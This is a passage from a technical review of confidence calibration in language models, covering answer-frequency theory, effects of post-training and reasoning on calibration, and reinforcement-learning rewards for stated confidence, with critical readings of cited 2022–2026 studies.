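The underconfidence can't come from measuring the most common answer's frequency on the same samples used to choose it, because that bias raises confidence. Accuracy is harder to rule out as a factor. Switching to chain of thought changes the form of the answer, but it also makes models much more accurate on these problems, and a calibrated model would have to become more consistent by the same amount. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore needed to measure foresight directly to argue that it is what matters.

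### Predicting calibration from foresight

They did this with five Qwen2.5 base models on GSM8K. For each model and answer style, they sampled 50 responses to every training question and extracted the final answers. They then trained a small set of additional weights, called a LoRA adapter, to produce those answers, including the wrong ones, directly from the question. In the chain-of-thought condition, this meant predicting the answer the model would have reached by reasoning, without writing out the reasoning.

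The researchers used Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, to measure how far the adapter's predictions were from the model's actual distribution of answers on questions held out from training. Models whose answers the adapter could predict well had low calibration error. The chain-of-thought conditions had high divergence and high calibration error, and so did the smallest model when it answered in full sentences.

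That last case supports the theory because the model's answers were hard to predict and poorly calibrated even though it wasn't reasoning. But the data cover only 15 combinations of model and style, all from one model family on one set of problems. Most of the poorly calibrated combinations used chain of thought, so some other effect of reasoning could produce much of the same correlation. A stronger test would compare reasoning problems on which a model is equally accurate but differs in how well it can predict its own answers.

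### What post-training does to calibration

The study's most controlled post-training comparison uses three versions of one model: the base model Mistral-7B, a version made from it by supervised fine-tuning on example responses, and a third made by training the second with direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to favor the better response in each of many pairs. When the models answered in full sentences, the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. The theory predicts this pattern, since only DPO departs from cross-entropy. But DPO also introduces new training data, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the objective.

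Nakkiran and colleagues blamed "RL (reinforcement learning) instruction-tuning" in their original abstract, but changed this to "instruction-tuning procedures" in the ICLR 2026 conference version. The broader wording fits the Mistral result better, because DPO trains the model on a fixed set of pairs and doesn't reward it for new responses as it produces them.

Post-training can harm calibration. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report documented a rise in calibration error after instruction tuning. The problem had looked easy to fix in 2022, when a single temperature adjustment largely corrected it in the models that Kadavath and colleagues tested.

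If one temperature is enough, post-training has mostly exaggerated the model's existing preferences. For example, it might square the odds between two answers, turning 60% into 69% and 80% into 94%. A temperature of 2 would restore both original values. *Semantic-Level Confidence Calibration of Language Models via Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) found that a single temperature can also improve calibration when answers are grouped by meaning. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb and colleagues, 2026) points out that most earlier research on semantic confidence tested discrimination and neglected calibration.

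Temperature scaling may not work as well on newer models. Müller and colleagues measured the probabilities that base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models gave to lettered options on four tests. Instruction tuning raised calibration error in most model families, but not in Mistral's. Many tuned models put almost all their probability on one letter for nearly every question. Müller and colleagues call this polarization and argue that temperature scaling can't recover information that the probabilities no longer contain.

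That conclusion is right if the scores are uninformative. But scores of 0.99 and 0.9999 look the same on a calibration plot, and the difference between them could still separate right answers from wrong ones. AUROC would measure whether it does. Müller and colleagues report AUROC values but don't use them to judge the methods, so we can't tell from the plots alone whether a temperature adjustment would help.

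Training to reason did not always cause polarization. OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Mistral's Magistral settled on one option early in their reasoning, and their probabilities collapsed. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 considered several options while reasoning and largely kept or improved on the calibration of their base models. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training explain this, but they could not test it without access to the developers' training details.

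Reinforcement learning might harm calibration less if the reward accounted for it. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes adding a second reward to the usual one for right answers. The training compares sampled answers to the same question and encourages agreement on right answers but not on wrong ones. This targets the problem in the 60/40 example above, where a model can earn more reward by repeating its best guess even when that guess is often wrong.

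### Tests of reasoning models in 2026

Müller and colleagues also tested answer frequency after long reasoning, and their result seems to contradict the prediction about chain of thought. They sampled ten responses per prompt from 12 instruction-tuned and reasoning models, on questions ranging from school science to graduate-level science (GPQA). Responses to GPQA averaged about 2,400 tokens. They report that answer frequency was well calibrated across models and subjects, but that stated confidence, P(True) and a method based on token probabilities were not.

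This doesn't refute the theory, which gives no reason to expect calibration in such models but doesn't rule it out. The study also left base models out of this experiment because they couldn't handle the task well enough. The result does count against the stronger claim that reasoning or post-training always breaks calibration, though how much depends on how the researchers scored the answers.

Müller and colleagues mainly summarize calibration by the correlation between confidence and accuracy across confidence levels. This correlation can be perfect even when calibration is poor. If answers at 60%, 80% and 100% confidence are right 20%, 30% and 40% of the time, the correlation is 1, but the model is overconfident by at least 40 points. They also judged the calibration plots to be well aligned, which is more relevant evidence.

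Scoring multiple-choice questions option by option makes overconfidence look smaller. The model judged each of the four options separately as correct or incorrect, and each judgment counted as one answer. Suppose a model always accepts the same option on a question and rejects the other three, and its chosen option is right on half the questions. All four judgments are right when the chosen option is right, and two are right when it is wrong, because the model still correctly rejects two options. Its agreement is 100%, but only 75% of its judgments are right, a gap of 25 points. The gap would be 50 points if only the chosen option were scored. The study's arithmetic problems avoid this weakness because the model had to produce a number.

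In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) scored the most common answer directly and found much worse calibration on GPQA. The data came from 53 participants in a graduate computer science course, who sampled OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models 50 times per question.

| Model and prompt | Mean frequency of the most common answer | Accuracy of that answer | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, no reasoning requested | 80% | 52% | 0.30 |
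| GPT-4.1 mini, chain of thought | 79% | 58% | 0.22 |
| GPT-4.1, no reasoning requested | 89% | 48% | 0.41 |

Chain of thought improved calibration in Ding's test but harmed it for the base models in Apple's study. The two results are compatible. In Ding's test, reasoning raised accuracy by six points and barely changed the frequency of the most common answer. Such a change reduces the calibration error of an overconfident model but would make a calibrated model underconfident. Whether reasoning helps or harms calibration may therefore depend on whether the model was overconfident to begin with.

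The size of the improvement is uncertain. Participants wrote their own prompts, and the model may sometimes have reasoned without being asked. Shuffling the options also showed that some of the agreement came from a tendency to pick options in certain positions. The full GPT-4.1's poor result is better supported. Ding repeated that comparison on 48 questions with recorded model versions, and GPT-4.1 again had an error of 0.41, against 0.34 for the mini model.

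The explanation of the base models' underconfidence depends on wrong answers being scattered. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) found that they scatter less when a post-trained model reasons. Two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, answered each question eight times with reasoning mode on and eight times with it off. Using the same weights in both conditions avoids the usual problem that reasoning models differ from other models in many ways at once.

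Althoubi measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same question agree, and found that it rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons, each of one model on one test. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, it rose from 38% to 51% for the smaller model and from 30% to 49% for the larger one. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so the errors came from fewer and probably harder questions. But the chance still rose in all nine comparisons with enough data when Althoubi included only questions that the model got wrong at least twice with reasoning and at least twice without it.

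A high answer frequency is more misleading when errors concentrate in this way. If a model gives 20 wrong answers in 50 attempts and they are all different, the right answer is still the most common. If it gives 30 wrong answers and they are all the same, the wrong answer is the most common, with 60% confidence. Althoubi did not report whether calibration error rose or fell, and the gain in accuracy could outweigh the effect of concentrated errors. The study also used post-trained weights in both modes, so it doesn't test the Apple theory's prediction for base models.

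### Texts with many claims

All of these tests reduce a response to one final answer. A chain of thought may run to thousands of tokens, but the grouping rule uses only the number or option at the end. Biographies and medical explanations have no such final answer.

If researchers treated a whole biography as one answer, 50 samples would probably contain 50 different sets of claims. Each set would have a frequency of 2%, and a single wrong date would make an otherwise accurate biography count as wrong. The theory also allows researchers to group biographies by the birth year they give, and they could then test whether the model can predict, before it starts writing, how often it will give each year. This would extend the theory to one chosen fact, but Nakkiran and colleagues did not test it, and it gives no rule for claims that appear in only some samples. Claim-level calibration first needs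 a way to identify claims and match them across samples.

Even for a single fact, the theory covers only the most common answer. If a model answers 1932 in 70% of its samples and 1934 in 20%, the theory supports reading the 70% as the probability that 1932 is right, but it doesn't support reading the 20% the same way for 1934. Calibrating every possible answer would require far more adjustments than Nakkiran and colleagues expect a model to learn. A long text written once may contain the less common year, and nothing in its wording would show that the model usually gives a different one.

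## The same model's confidence on facts and on reasoning

In most studies that compare a model's confidence on facts with its confidence on reasoning, the model states its confidence as a percentage. The theory in the previous section covers answer frequency, so it doesn't apply to these percentages. The researchers cited below tested models as released, without further training them to state confidence.

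### Missing facts and slips in a calculation

If a model does not know who won an obscure award in 2010, that gap exists before it starts to answer. The question often makes the risk of error clear, because language models tend to fail on obscure awards. In a long multiplication, however, the model may know the method and still copy a digit wrongly in the ninth step, and nothing in the question shows that this will happen.

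The chance of a slip is also hard to estimate in advance because small errors in judging each step's reliability compound. If a solution takes 20 steps and each has an independent 99% chance of being right, the whole solution has an 82% chance of being right. At 98% per step, that falls to 67%. A model that estimates its reliability at 99% per step when it is actually 98% is therefore overconfident by 15 percentage points about the final answer.

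*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) argues that recall and reasoning need different tests because whether a model can solve a problem may become clear only as it works. *CALIBER* (2026), which describes a training method, treats confidence before and after reasoning as estimates of two different quantities. If a model solves a problem in six of ten attempts, the ideal confidence before an attempt is 60%. Afterwards, a perfect judge would give 100% to each of the six right answers and 0% to the four wrong ones. If this account is correct, working through a question should make a model's confidence more accurate, and the gain should be larger on reasoning than on recall.

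### Confidence before and after solving

In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 750 questions from TriviaQA, 500 mathematics problems from Mathematics Stack Exchange, and 400 logic puzzles from RiddleBench. Each model first saw only the question and was told to estimate its chance of solving it without trying to. It then answered the question using a chain of thought. Finally, it saw the question and its own answer, and estimated the probability that the answer was right.

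| Model | Questions | Calibration error before | Calibration error after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | TriviaQA | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.567 | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mathematics | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.719 | 0.751 |
| GPT-5.4 | Logic | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.679 | 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | TriviaQA | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.703 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mathematics | 0.188 | 0.108 | 0.500 | 0.791 |
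| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Logic | 0.341 | 0.472 | 0.767 | 0.695 |

Both percentages refer to the same answers, so accuracy is the same before and after, and any change in calibration error must come from a change in confidence. On TriviaQA the error was comparatively small and barely changed. On mathematics it fell for both models. On logic it fell for GPT-5.4 but rose for Claude, from 0.341 to 0.472, and the 95% intervals do not overlap. If nearly all of that error is overconfidence, Claude's average confidence in its puzzle answers rose by about 13 points after it wrote out its reasoning, although at least 47% of them were wrong.

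Claude's result on logic looks like an exception. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) also compared confidence before and after answering, across closed and open models, with 1,800 samples per domain. Confidence after answering was better in nearly all settings, usually by a modest amount, with the largest gains in mathematics.

Low calibration error did not always come with good discrimination. GPT-5.4 had its smallest calibration error on TriviaQA, but its confidence was also worst there at separating right answers from wrong ones. Claude's results on mathematics fit the account of slips best. Its confidence before solving was no better than chance at predicting which problems it would get right, but its confidence after solving had an AUROC of 0.791.

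The study probably exaggerates the contrast between recall and reasoning because Kale limited every response to 450 tokens. That is enough for a trivia answer but can cut off a long solution, and a solution without a final answer would count as wrong even if its reasoning was sound. The limit may explain part of Claude's result on logic, if Claude gave high confidence to unfinished work that looked correct.

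Claude's mathematics results also seem to rest on far fewer than 500 problems. Kale reports that Claude's Brier score after solving was 0.140, with a margin of ±0.047. Squared errors lie between 0 and 1, so with that average, the margin for 500 problems can't be much above ±0.03. A margin of ±0.047 implies about 200 problems at most.

Two annotators also sorted 200 of the wrong answers by type. Average confidence was highest for answers containing invented facts or misused theorems (84% before solving and 76% after) and lowest for answers that failed through bad reasoning. Confidence therefore gives little warning when the model fills in a missing fact with a plausible invention, but it is often lower on a hard puzzle even before the model tries to solve it. The change in confidence after solving did not distinguish the types of error.

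### Facts and mathematics at equal accuracy

TriviaQA mostly asks about well-known facts, and calibration looks much worse on less familiar ones. Kale had native speakers of Marathi, a language of western India, write 201 questions about local news. On these questions, GPT-5.4's confidence before answering had a calibration error of 0.421 and Claude's had an error of 0.378, about as bad as on mathematics or logic. Translating TriviaQA into Marathi raised either model's error by about 0.05 at most, so the language was not the main problem. In the test by Wang and colleagues described earlier, GPT-5.4's stated confidence had an even higher error of 0.52 on SimpleQA.

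On the local questions, the models' errors fell to 0.287 and 0.255 once they had seen their own answers, a larger drop than either model had on mathematics. This also weakens the idea that answering first helps mainly with reasoning.

Comparing a model's confidence on recall and reasoning is fairer when the model is equally accurate on both tests. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) published figures that allow this comparison. They tested models on 1,000 questions from each of several sets and asked for confidence in one of ten labeled bands, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The factual questions came from TriviaQA and NonambigQA, a set chosen to avoid ambiguous wording. The mathematics questions came from two multiple-choice tests, MMLU-Pro and the harder SuperGPQA. The table pairs tests of similar difficulty for two models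 that were not trained for long reasoning.

| Model | Test | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | TriviaQA | 72% | 0.129 | 0.769 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | MMLU-Pro mathematics | 67% | 0.094 | 0.806 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | NonambigQA | 52% | 0.297 | 0.720 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | SuperGPQA mathematics | 49% | 0.230 | 0.621 |
| GLM-4-32B | TriviaQA | 81% | 0.084 | 0.675 |
| GLM-4-32B | MMLU-Pro mathematics | 80% | 0.067 | 0.794 |
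| GLM-4-32B | NonambigQA | 64% | 0.246 | 0.643 |
| GLM-4-32B | SuperGPQA mathematics | 61% | 0.208 | 0.681 |

In all four pairs, the model was slightly better calibrated on mathematics than on facts, even though it was slightly less accurate on mathematics. The answer format may explain this. Yoon and colleagues noticed that models often gave 95% confidence when their calculated answer was among the options, and 85% when it wasn't and they had to pick the nearest one. Open trivia questions don't provide this clue. The table therefore doesn't show that good calibration is easier in mathematics, but it is evidence against the idea that models are inherently better calibrated on recall.

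*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 60 problems from the AIME, a demanding American school mathematics competition, with no answer options and five runs per problem. DeepSeek-V3 got 23% right on the AIME and 21% on SimpleQA, with similar calibration errors of 0.570 and 0.515. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got 68% right on the AIME and 30% on SimpleQA, with calibration errors of 0.136 and 0.324. Its AUROC was 0.942 on the AIME and 0.705 on SimpleQA. R1 shows the opposite of Kale's pattern, since its confidence was much more reliable on reasoning than on recall.

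Accuracy explains most of these reversals. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, tested four reasoning models on five sets of questions and found that each model's calibration error fell as its accuracy rose. The correlation ranged from −0.69 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to −1 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. A model that stated roughly the same high confidence on every test would produce this pattern.

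### A difficulty scale that models share

When models lower their confidence on factual questions, they mostly do so on the same ones. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) distinguishes difficulty, which describes a problem relative to a population of answerers, from confidence, which belongs to one model and its answer. A model could give sensible percentages on trivia by judging how hard each question is for language models in general, without any information about what it has itself retained.

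Moran and Whiting looked for information of the second kind in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (May 2026). They asked 20 models to say only yes or no to whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, covering general knowledge, a range of academic subjects, law, two levels of mathematics and scientific programming. Moran and Whiting use "calibration" to mean discrimination, so their results don't show whether any model's confidence was too high or too low.

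Two models can rank questions identically by difficulty and still often give different answers, because they can have different thresholds for answering yes. If one answers yes to 90 of 100 questions and another to only 40, all among those 90, they differ on half the questions and the ordinary correlation between their answers is only 0.27. Moran and Whiting therefore used the tetrachoric correlation, which estimates how closely the underlying rankings agree. On the general-knowledge questions, a single shared factor accounted for about 55% of the variation in confidence, and the models differed mainly in their thresholds.

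The researchers then checked whether, when two models disagreed, the more confident one was more likely to be right. On general knowledge the relationship was tiny, 0.037 on a scale where 0 means none and 1 means perfect agreement, and it disappeared among models of similar accuracy. The average of all the models' replies often predicted one model's success better than that model's own replies did. For example, when Claude 3 Haiku was asked each general-knowledge question 20 times, its replies predicted which of its answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.622, while the average of the 20 models' replies predicted this with an AUROC of 0.750.

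If every model fails on the same questions, their confidence should follow the same difficulty scale. But the models' shared idea of difficulty was only partly right. On general knowledge, its correlation with actual difficulty was 0.59 over all questions and 0.23 after Moran and Whiting excluded questions on which nearly all the models agreed or had the same result. A single yes or no is also a coarse measure, and percentages might reveal more knowledge specific to each model.

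On the easier mathematics set, the more confident model did tend to be the better one, even among models of equal accuracy. This happened because many reasoning models started solving a problem when asked whether they could solve it. The effect came almost entirely from pairs in which only one model had reasoning training. The reasoning models' confidence "before" solving was thus partly confidence after solving, which would blur any comparison of before and after. In Kale's study, Claude's AUROC on mathematics before solving was at chance level, which suggests that it followed the instruction not to try the problems.

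Moran and Whiting found no single shared scale on the mathematics and programming questions, but they treat this as exploratory because the data violated their method's assumptions.

The researchers also built a simple classifier to predict whether a model would get a question right from the text it wrote while judging its confidence, using features such as the text's length and the number of words like "maybe" and "stuck". When trained on one mathematics set and tested on the other, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.64 in one direction and 0.68 in the other. When trained on mathematics and tested on recall, or the reverse, it was close to chance. The surface signs that help predict errors in mathematics therefore don't help predict errors in recall, at least for a classifier this crude. Within recall, a classifier trained on general knowledge scored 0.67 on legal questions, but one trained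 on legal questions scored only 0.51 on general knowledge.

### Does longer reasoning make a model overconfident?

In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) argue that reasoning can make a language model overconfident. In their theoretical model, a language model settles on a first answer and then writes reasoning that supports it. Each supporting sentence raises its confidence but not its chance of being right. That conclusion follows from the assumption that the first answer never changes, so only experiments can show how often real models behave this way.

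Hiremath and Hiremath's own experiment points in the other direction. They gave 47 trick questions to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, with prompts asking for no reasoning, a little, a moderate amount or a lot. Between no reasoning and the most reasoning, accuracy rose from 46% to 74%, and the gap between average confidence and accuracy fell from 0.493 to 0.245. They emphasize the calibration error, which they report as 0.044 with no reasoning, 0.104 with a little and 0.015 with the most. But calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so the two sets of figures can't describe the same answers. Only 42% of the study's responses were usable, which is another reason to give the result little weight.

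Llama's average confidence rose from 95% to 98%, so its overconfidence fell only because reasoning made more of its answers right.

Zeng and colleagues' results on the AIME show nearly the same thing. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a model of the same size and base trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. Accuracy was 10% for Qwen2.5-32B and 66% for the reasoning model, while calibration error fell from 0.752 to 0.240. If all of that error was overconfidence, average confidence rose from about 85% to 90%. The reasoning model's confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.813 compared with 0.695, so higher accuracy doesn't account for all of the improvement.

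On questions of pure recall, reasoning adds little accuracy and can worsen calibration by raising confidence. Mei and colleagues ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered calibration error by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly and calibration error rose by much more. On questions that the models got wrong at every level of effort, more effort raised calibration error by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. Since accuracy on those questions was zero, the increases came entirely from higher confidence.

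Reasoning models may also decline to answer less often. Zeng and colleagues counted 2,492 questions that Qwen2.5-32B did not attempt across SimpleQA and FreshQA, a test that includes recent facts. The reasoning version left 76 unattempted, but its accuracy was at most two percentage points higher.

Yoon and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion, even on factual questions. Their reasoning models were better calibrated than the ordinary versions in 33 of 36 comparisons. The researchers also edited the reasoning of one model, the one Zeng and colleagues tested on the AIME, and asked for its confidence again. The model's calibration error on TriviaQA was 0.042 with its full reasoning and 0.150 with none, although accuracy was only three points lower without reasoning. When they removed only the passages in which the model considered alternatives or changed course, the error was 0.161.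 Considering other answers therefore seems to have made the stated confidence more realistic, independently of accuracy.

Yoon and colleagues' finding is compatible with the harm Mei and colleagues found on SimpleQA, because Yoon and colleagues mainly compared reasoning with little or no reasoning, while Mei and colleagues compared more reasoning with less in models that already reasoned. Most of the benefit could come from considering a few alternatives, after which further text would add confidence but no information. When Yoon and colleagues forced their models to continue by adding the word "Wait" to finished reasoning, calibration did not reliably improve.

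How a model is asked for its confidence matters at least as much. Mei and colleagues asked for a number from 0 to 100, and Yoon and colleagues asked for a labeled band. When Yoon and colleagues also asked for a plain probability in a side experiment, most of the reasoning models' advantage in calibration disappeared. On TriviaQA, the calibration error of a Qwen-based reasoning model rose from 0.042 to 0.184, close to the ordinary model's 0.195. On NonambigQA, reasoning models had no lower error than their ordinary versions in three of four pairs. Their advantage in discrimination held up better. For the same Qwen-based pair on NonambigQA, AUROC was 0.770 for the reasoning model and 0.672 for the ordinary one.

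Whether reasoning improves or worsens calibration can depend on how confidence is measured. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. Reasoning worsened the calibration of confidence based on token probabilities in most settings, but improved the calibration of confidence based on answer frequency in all 16 comparisons. A likely reason is that once the written reasoning has named an answer, the model assigns a very high probability to repeating it.

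In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to guess how much confidence experts had assigned to statements from climate reports, from low to very high. They ran a similar test on whether substances cause cancer. With more reasoning, the model guessed higher labels, which the researchers count as overconfidence. This result seems to support the case against long reasoning, but the study did not measure how sure the model was of its own guesses, and a model can guess "high" while being quite unsure that the label is right.

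Models also differ in how seeing their own finished reasoning affects their calibration. Mei and colleagues showed each model's reasoning to a fresh copy of the same model and asked for a new confidence in the original answer. When the prompt told the copy to look for flaws, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 became better calibrated, especially on SimpleQA, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident. On logic, Kale found that GPT-5.4's calibration improved after it saw its own answers and Claude Sonnet 4.6's got worse. But the same step improved Claude's calibration on mathematics, so neither the model nor the task alone is enough to predict the effect.

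## Training confidence on one kind of task and testing it on another

The models in the previous section had no special training in judging their own answers. Researchers can train a model to do this on one kind of task and then check whether its confidence also improves on another. Most of the recent experiments train on mathematics and test on facts. The most direct test that trains on facts and tests on reasoning dates from 2022.

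### From trivia to arithmetic

Kadavath and colleagues used trivia questions to train a 52-billion-parameter base model to predict P(IK), the probability that it would answer a question correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and counted the correct ones. If 20 were correct, the question went into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know", so the ideal prediction was two-thirds. The prediction came from a value head, an extra output that converts the model's internal state at the end of the question into a probability. Training adjusted the whole model as well as the head.

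P(IK) was very well calibrated on trivia questions held out from training. The researchers then tested it on arithmetic, writing Python functions, guessing the last word of a passage (the LAMBADA test) and GSM8K word problems. For comparison, they trained another version on trivia, arithmetic, Python and LAMBADA together. Neither version was trained on GSM8K.

| Test | AUROC, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on trivia only | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
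|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The AUROC here measures how well the model's confidence separates questions it usually gets right from those it usually gets wrong. After training on trivia alone, this ability carried over to arithmetic, with an AUROC of 0.928, compared with 0.987 after training on arithmetic as well. Calibration did not carry over, as the Brier score on arithmetic was more than four times as high as after training on both.

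An invented example shows how P(IK) can rank questions well even when its values are far from accurate. Suppose a model always solves half of the sums, where its P(IK) is 40%, and never solves the other half, where its P(IK) is 10%. The ranking is perfect, with an AUROC of 1. The Brier score is still (0.6² + 0.1²) / 2 = 0.185, mainly because 40% is much too low for sums that the model always solves. The real predictions were probably wrong in a similar way, since Kadavath and colleagues found that P(IK) was mostly too low outside trivia.

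LAMBADA was the worst case. P(IK) was low for nearly every passage, and the Brier score of 0.431 was much worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%.

The GSM8K Brier scores are less informative, because the model failed most of those problems and any consistently low prediction would score well. The calibration plots are more useful, and they show that P(IK) was mostly too low on GSM8K after training on trivia alone and too high after training on the four tasks. The broader training still improved the ranking of problems the model had never trained on.

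Arithmetic may have been an easy case for discrimination. Longer numbers make a sum harder, so a predictor could rank sums well by their length, without any information about the model. Kadavath and colleagues raised the same concern about P(IK) in general. To check, they compared two models of roughly equal ability trained on different data. Each model predicted its own successes somewhat better than the other's, which suggests some self-knowledge, but the effect was small. P(IK) also rose when a math problem came with a useful hint, although the training questions had no hints.

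### A shift within arithmetic

Lin and colleagues tested a smaller change of task in the same year. They trained GPT-3 to state its confidence on about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions, then tested it on other kinds of arithmetic. The target confidence for each training question was GPT-3's average accuracy on questions of that type, such as sums with a certain number of digits. These targets teach a model how hard each type is, but not which of its answers within a type are wrong.

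As described earlier, the trained confidence had a much smaller calibration error than a constant guess on questions with several right answers, but a larger one on multiplication and division. The mean squared errors help to show whether the confidence carried any information. For a constant guess,

squared error = accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + (accuracy − guess)².

On questions with several right answers, the constant's squared error was 0.341 and its gap from the accuracy was 0.311, which implies that GPT-3 got about 58% right. The best possible constant, 58%, would have had a squared error of 0.244. The trained confidence had a lower error, 0.220, so it must have distinguished right answers from wrong ones to some extent.

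The same calculation for multiplication and division gives an accuracy of about 18% and a score of 0.146 for the best constant. The trained confidence scored 0.155, so anyone using its percentages unadjusted would have done no better than with a constant. It may still have ranked the answers usefully, since squared error rises with miscalibration as well as with poor ranking.

Lin and colleagues also trained GPT-3 to assign a probability to "True" after its own answer, a trained version of P(True). This method showed the reverse pattern, with a calibration error of only 7.1 points on multiplication and division but 38.4 points on questions with several right answers. The two methods trained the same model on the same arithmetic problems but succeeded on different tests, so either one could have looked clearly better in a study that used only one of those tests.

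### Rewards for accurate confidence

Most experiments from 2025 and 2026 train stated confidence by reinforcement learning on mathematics, where a program can check the final answer cheaply. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards only right answers, so a model loses nothing by stating 99% every time. RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which Damani and colleagues introduced in 2025, subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence:

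reward = *r* − (*p* − *r*)²,

where *p* is the stated confidence and *r* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a probability *q* of being right, the expected reward is 2*pq* − *p*². This is highest when *p* equals *q*. With a 30% chance of being right, stating 30% earns 0.09 on average, while stating 90% earns −0.27. The best achievable reward is *q*², so the model also gains by getting more answers right.

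Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, derived the same reward from a different starting point. They imagined users who want an answer only if the model's confidence in it is above some threshold, and averaged the reward over all possible thresholds. Their first attempt put the threshold in the prompt, but the model refused about equally often at every threshold. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on DAPO-Math-17k, a set of mathematics problems.

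In *CALIBER*, the model states its confidence as a percentage before and after reasoning, and the reward scores both. It compares the first percentage with the share of the model's attempts at that problem that succeed, and the second with whether this particular answer is right. The figures below are for the second percentage. The researchers trained two models from Cohere, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, on 30,000 problems from the Big-Math collection.

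*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) used the same training problems, mainly with Qwen2.5-7B. The model states its confidence in its reasoning and its confidence in its answer as separate percentages. The reward is the RLCR formula minus a penalty. When the answer is right, the penalty is 0.4 times the squared difference between the two confidences. When the answer is wrong, it is 0.15 times the square of the confidence in the reasoning.

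The table shows how these models did on factual questions after training only on mathematics. The RLCR figures come from reruns in the CALIBER and RL-ARC studies. "Before" means before any training for accurate confidence.

| Method and model | Factual test | Calibration error, before → after | AUROC, before → after | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu's method, Qwen3-4B | SimpleQA | 0.821 → 0.459 | 0.561 → 0.704 | 0.341 |
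| RLCR, Cohere 7B | TriviaQA | 0.276 → 0.161 | 0.763 → 0.814 | 0.198 |
| CALIBER, Cohere 7B | TriviaQA | 0.276 → 0.082 | 0.763 → 0.809 | 0.173 |
| RLCR, Cohere 7B | SimpleQA | 0.720 → 0.546 | 0.592 → 0.655 | 0.399 |
| CALIBER, Cohere 7B | SimpleQA | 0.720 → 0.296 | 0.592 → 0.669 | 0.163 |
| RLCR, Cohere 30B | TriviaQA | 0.298 → 0.144 | 0.597 → 0.808 | 0.197 |
| CALIBER, Cohere 30B | TriviaQA | 0.298 → 0.111 | 0.597 → 0.857 | 0.170 |
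| RLCR, Cohere 30B | SimpleQA | 0.887 → 0.437 | 0.583 → 0.670 | 0.268 |
| CALIBER, Cohere 30B | SimpleQA | 0.887 → 0.399 | 0.583 → 0.673 | 0.214 |
| RLCR, Qwen2.5-7B | Average of three | 0.56 → 0.23 | 0.51 → 0.54 | 0.29 |
| RL-ARC, Qwen2.5-7B | Average of three | 0.56 → 0.19 | 0.51 → 0.54 | 0.27 |

Calibration error fell in every row, often by more than half. These models had been very overconfident about facts, and training on mathematics made them less so. They were still far from calibrated on SimpleQA, where they got only about 5% of the questions right. If nearly all of its remaining error was overconfidence, Wu and colleagues' model stated an average confidence of about 52% there.

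Their abstract describes the model's calibration error on SimpleQA as on par with that of Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. That is fair for Gemini, at 0.451, but Grok-4's error was much lower, at 0.307. The comparison is also hard to interpret because both of those models got about half of the questions right, and higher accuracy by itself lowers an overconfident model's calibration error.

On held-out mathematics problems, the kind of task it was trained on, CALIBER's 7-billion-parameter model had a calibration error of 0.028. Its calibration error on TriviaQA was nearly three times as high, though its AUROC was almost the same (0.809, compared with 0.806 on mathematics). Kadavath and colleagues found a stronger form of this pattern in the opposite direction, from trivia to mathematics.

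### How much of the gain is just lower confidence?

Lowering an overconfident model's percentages would also have reduced these calibration errors. Wu and colleagues describe what their model learned as a transferable "meta-skill". To support that description, the model's confidence must do better than a constant guess and separate right answers from wrong ones.

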